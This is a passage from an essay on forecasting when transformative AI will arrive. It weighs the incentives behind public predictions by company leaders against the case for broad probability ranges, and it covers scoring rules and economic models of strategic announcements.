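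A forecaster's motive does not show that the forecast is false. If the head of a company would say "within two years" whatever his evidence showed, a listener should ignore the statement and keep her prior rather than move toward a later date. Taylor's record illustrates why readers should examine the motive and the facts separately. In 2023 she expected AI to still fail a kind of word puzzle in 2025, and she marked the forecast false because she had underestimated progress.

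Amodei's incentives also conflict. Redwood Research notes that he gains if people think AI is advancing quickly and that his predictions came true. But Anthropic's plan for reducing AI's dangers depends partly on people trusting what the company says about them. Like Valsecchi's expert, he has to weigh his current influence against his future credibility.

### The case for wide ranges

Ord recommends "broad timelines", meaning a probability spread over many years, instead of arguing for short or long timelines. His first reason is that well-informed people still disagree, so anyone who names a narrow range must assume that many equally capable people are wrong, although those people may have evidence or experience that the forecaster lacks. His second is that many people on supposedly opposing sides already hold wide, overlapping ranges. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is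 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

A single number leaves all of this out. Ord expects most people to hear "four years" as "between three and five", and to start complaining once the named year has passed. He adds that people who worry about AI should be less willing to say things that would discredit them if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive. That is sensible advice, but it is also a reputational motive for stating a wide range, which his honest uncertainty already supports. An expert who privately held a narrower range could give the same reasons for stating a wider one.

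One objection is that nobody can act on a range of 97 years. Ord worries that government ministers will treat it as permission to believe whichever date they like. He suggests asking for the probability that matters to a particular decision. A book might take five years to plan, publish and have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world before then, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He also divides Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms, each of which a government can plan for: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

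Scoring is a harder problem. A rule like the one LEAP uses for percentiles would give an 80% range one penalty point for each year of its width and ten for each year by which the outcome falls outside it. Ord's range gets 97 points even if it contains the answer. A range from 2027 to 2030 gets 3 points if it is right, and would beat Ord's as long as such AI arrived before about 2039. An honest forecaster still expects to do best by stating her real range, but if that range is broad, it may take many years to look better than a narrow one.

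Forecasts can be scored sooner if they give separate probabilities for fixed dates. Ord gives about a 20% chance within five years, and Kokotajlo about 50% by 2030. Their definitions differ somewhat, but the result will favour Ord by roughly 1.6 to 1 if neither event has happened by the end of 2030, and Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1 if both have. Either result would be modest evidence, and it will take more than four years to get.

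### Named forecasts and anonymous answers

Amodei's forecast of an even chance within one to three years is far earlier than the LEAP medians, which imply an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. Differences in wording probably don't explain the whole gap. But not all named forecasters choose early dates. In Taylor's collection, Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AGI during the current presidential term, while Ilya Sutskever, who heads another AI company, gives five to twenty years for AI that learns as well as a person. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, says that AI able to do any intellectual task is decades away or more.

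Selection alone could produce a large gap. Suppose researchers' honest median dates follow a bell curve centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of ten years, and only the earliest tenth go on to lead AI companies. The leaders' average date would be about 2027 even if none of them exaggerated. Their beliefs would have led them to that work, and reporters would then seek them out because of it.

Leaders may also know more, because they see models before the public does and know what their companies plan to build. Todd found that company leaders overestimated recent progress only slightly, which fits this explanation and counts against the idea that their short-range forecasts are mostly exaggeration. But a leader can be well informed about next year's models and still be too confident about AGI, which may depend on solving problems that nobody has encountered yet.

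The models of strategic announcements differ on how attaching the forecaster's name should change a forecast. The table compares what the same person would say publicly and confidentially, if listeners take announcements fairly literally.

| Explanation | Public forecast compared with the confidential one |
|---|---|
| Selection, inside information or sincere error | The same |
| Crawford and Sobel: the expert wants more investment or precaution than the listener does | Earlier |
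| Valsecchi: the expert expects disbelief and wants to correct it | More extreme, so earlier if she thinks AGI is close |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen: the expert shares her audience's doubts about her ability | Closer to what that audience expects |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen: the most accurate forecaster wins a prize | Further from the consensus, in either direction |
| Morris: listeners suspect experts of promoting AI | Later, among experts who don't want to look like promoters |

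Amodei's public remarks fit Valsecchi's model fairly well. He told an audience in 2025 that he was trying to spread the message because most people still thought of AI as chatbots. But someone who simply believed the message would give the same explanation, and Amodei also told that audience he might be wrong.

Under Morris's model, some of the gap could come from academics who expect early AGI but give later dates in public so as not to sound like salesmen. Anonymity should remove much of that motive, so they should give earlier dates to LEAP than to reporters.

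Comparing leaders with panelists can't separate these explanations, because the two groups are different people with different information. But the LEAP panel includes employees of AI companies. If the institute compared these employees' confidential answers with their own public statements from about the same time, using the same definition of AGI, neither selection nor inside information could explain any difference.
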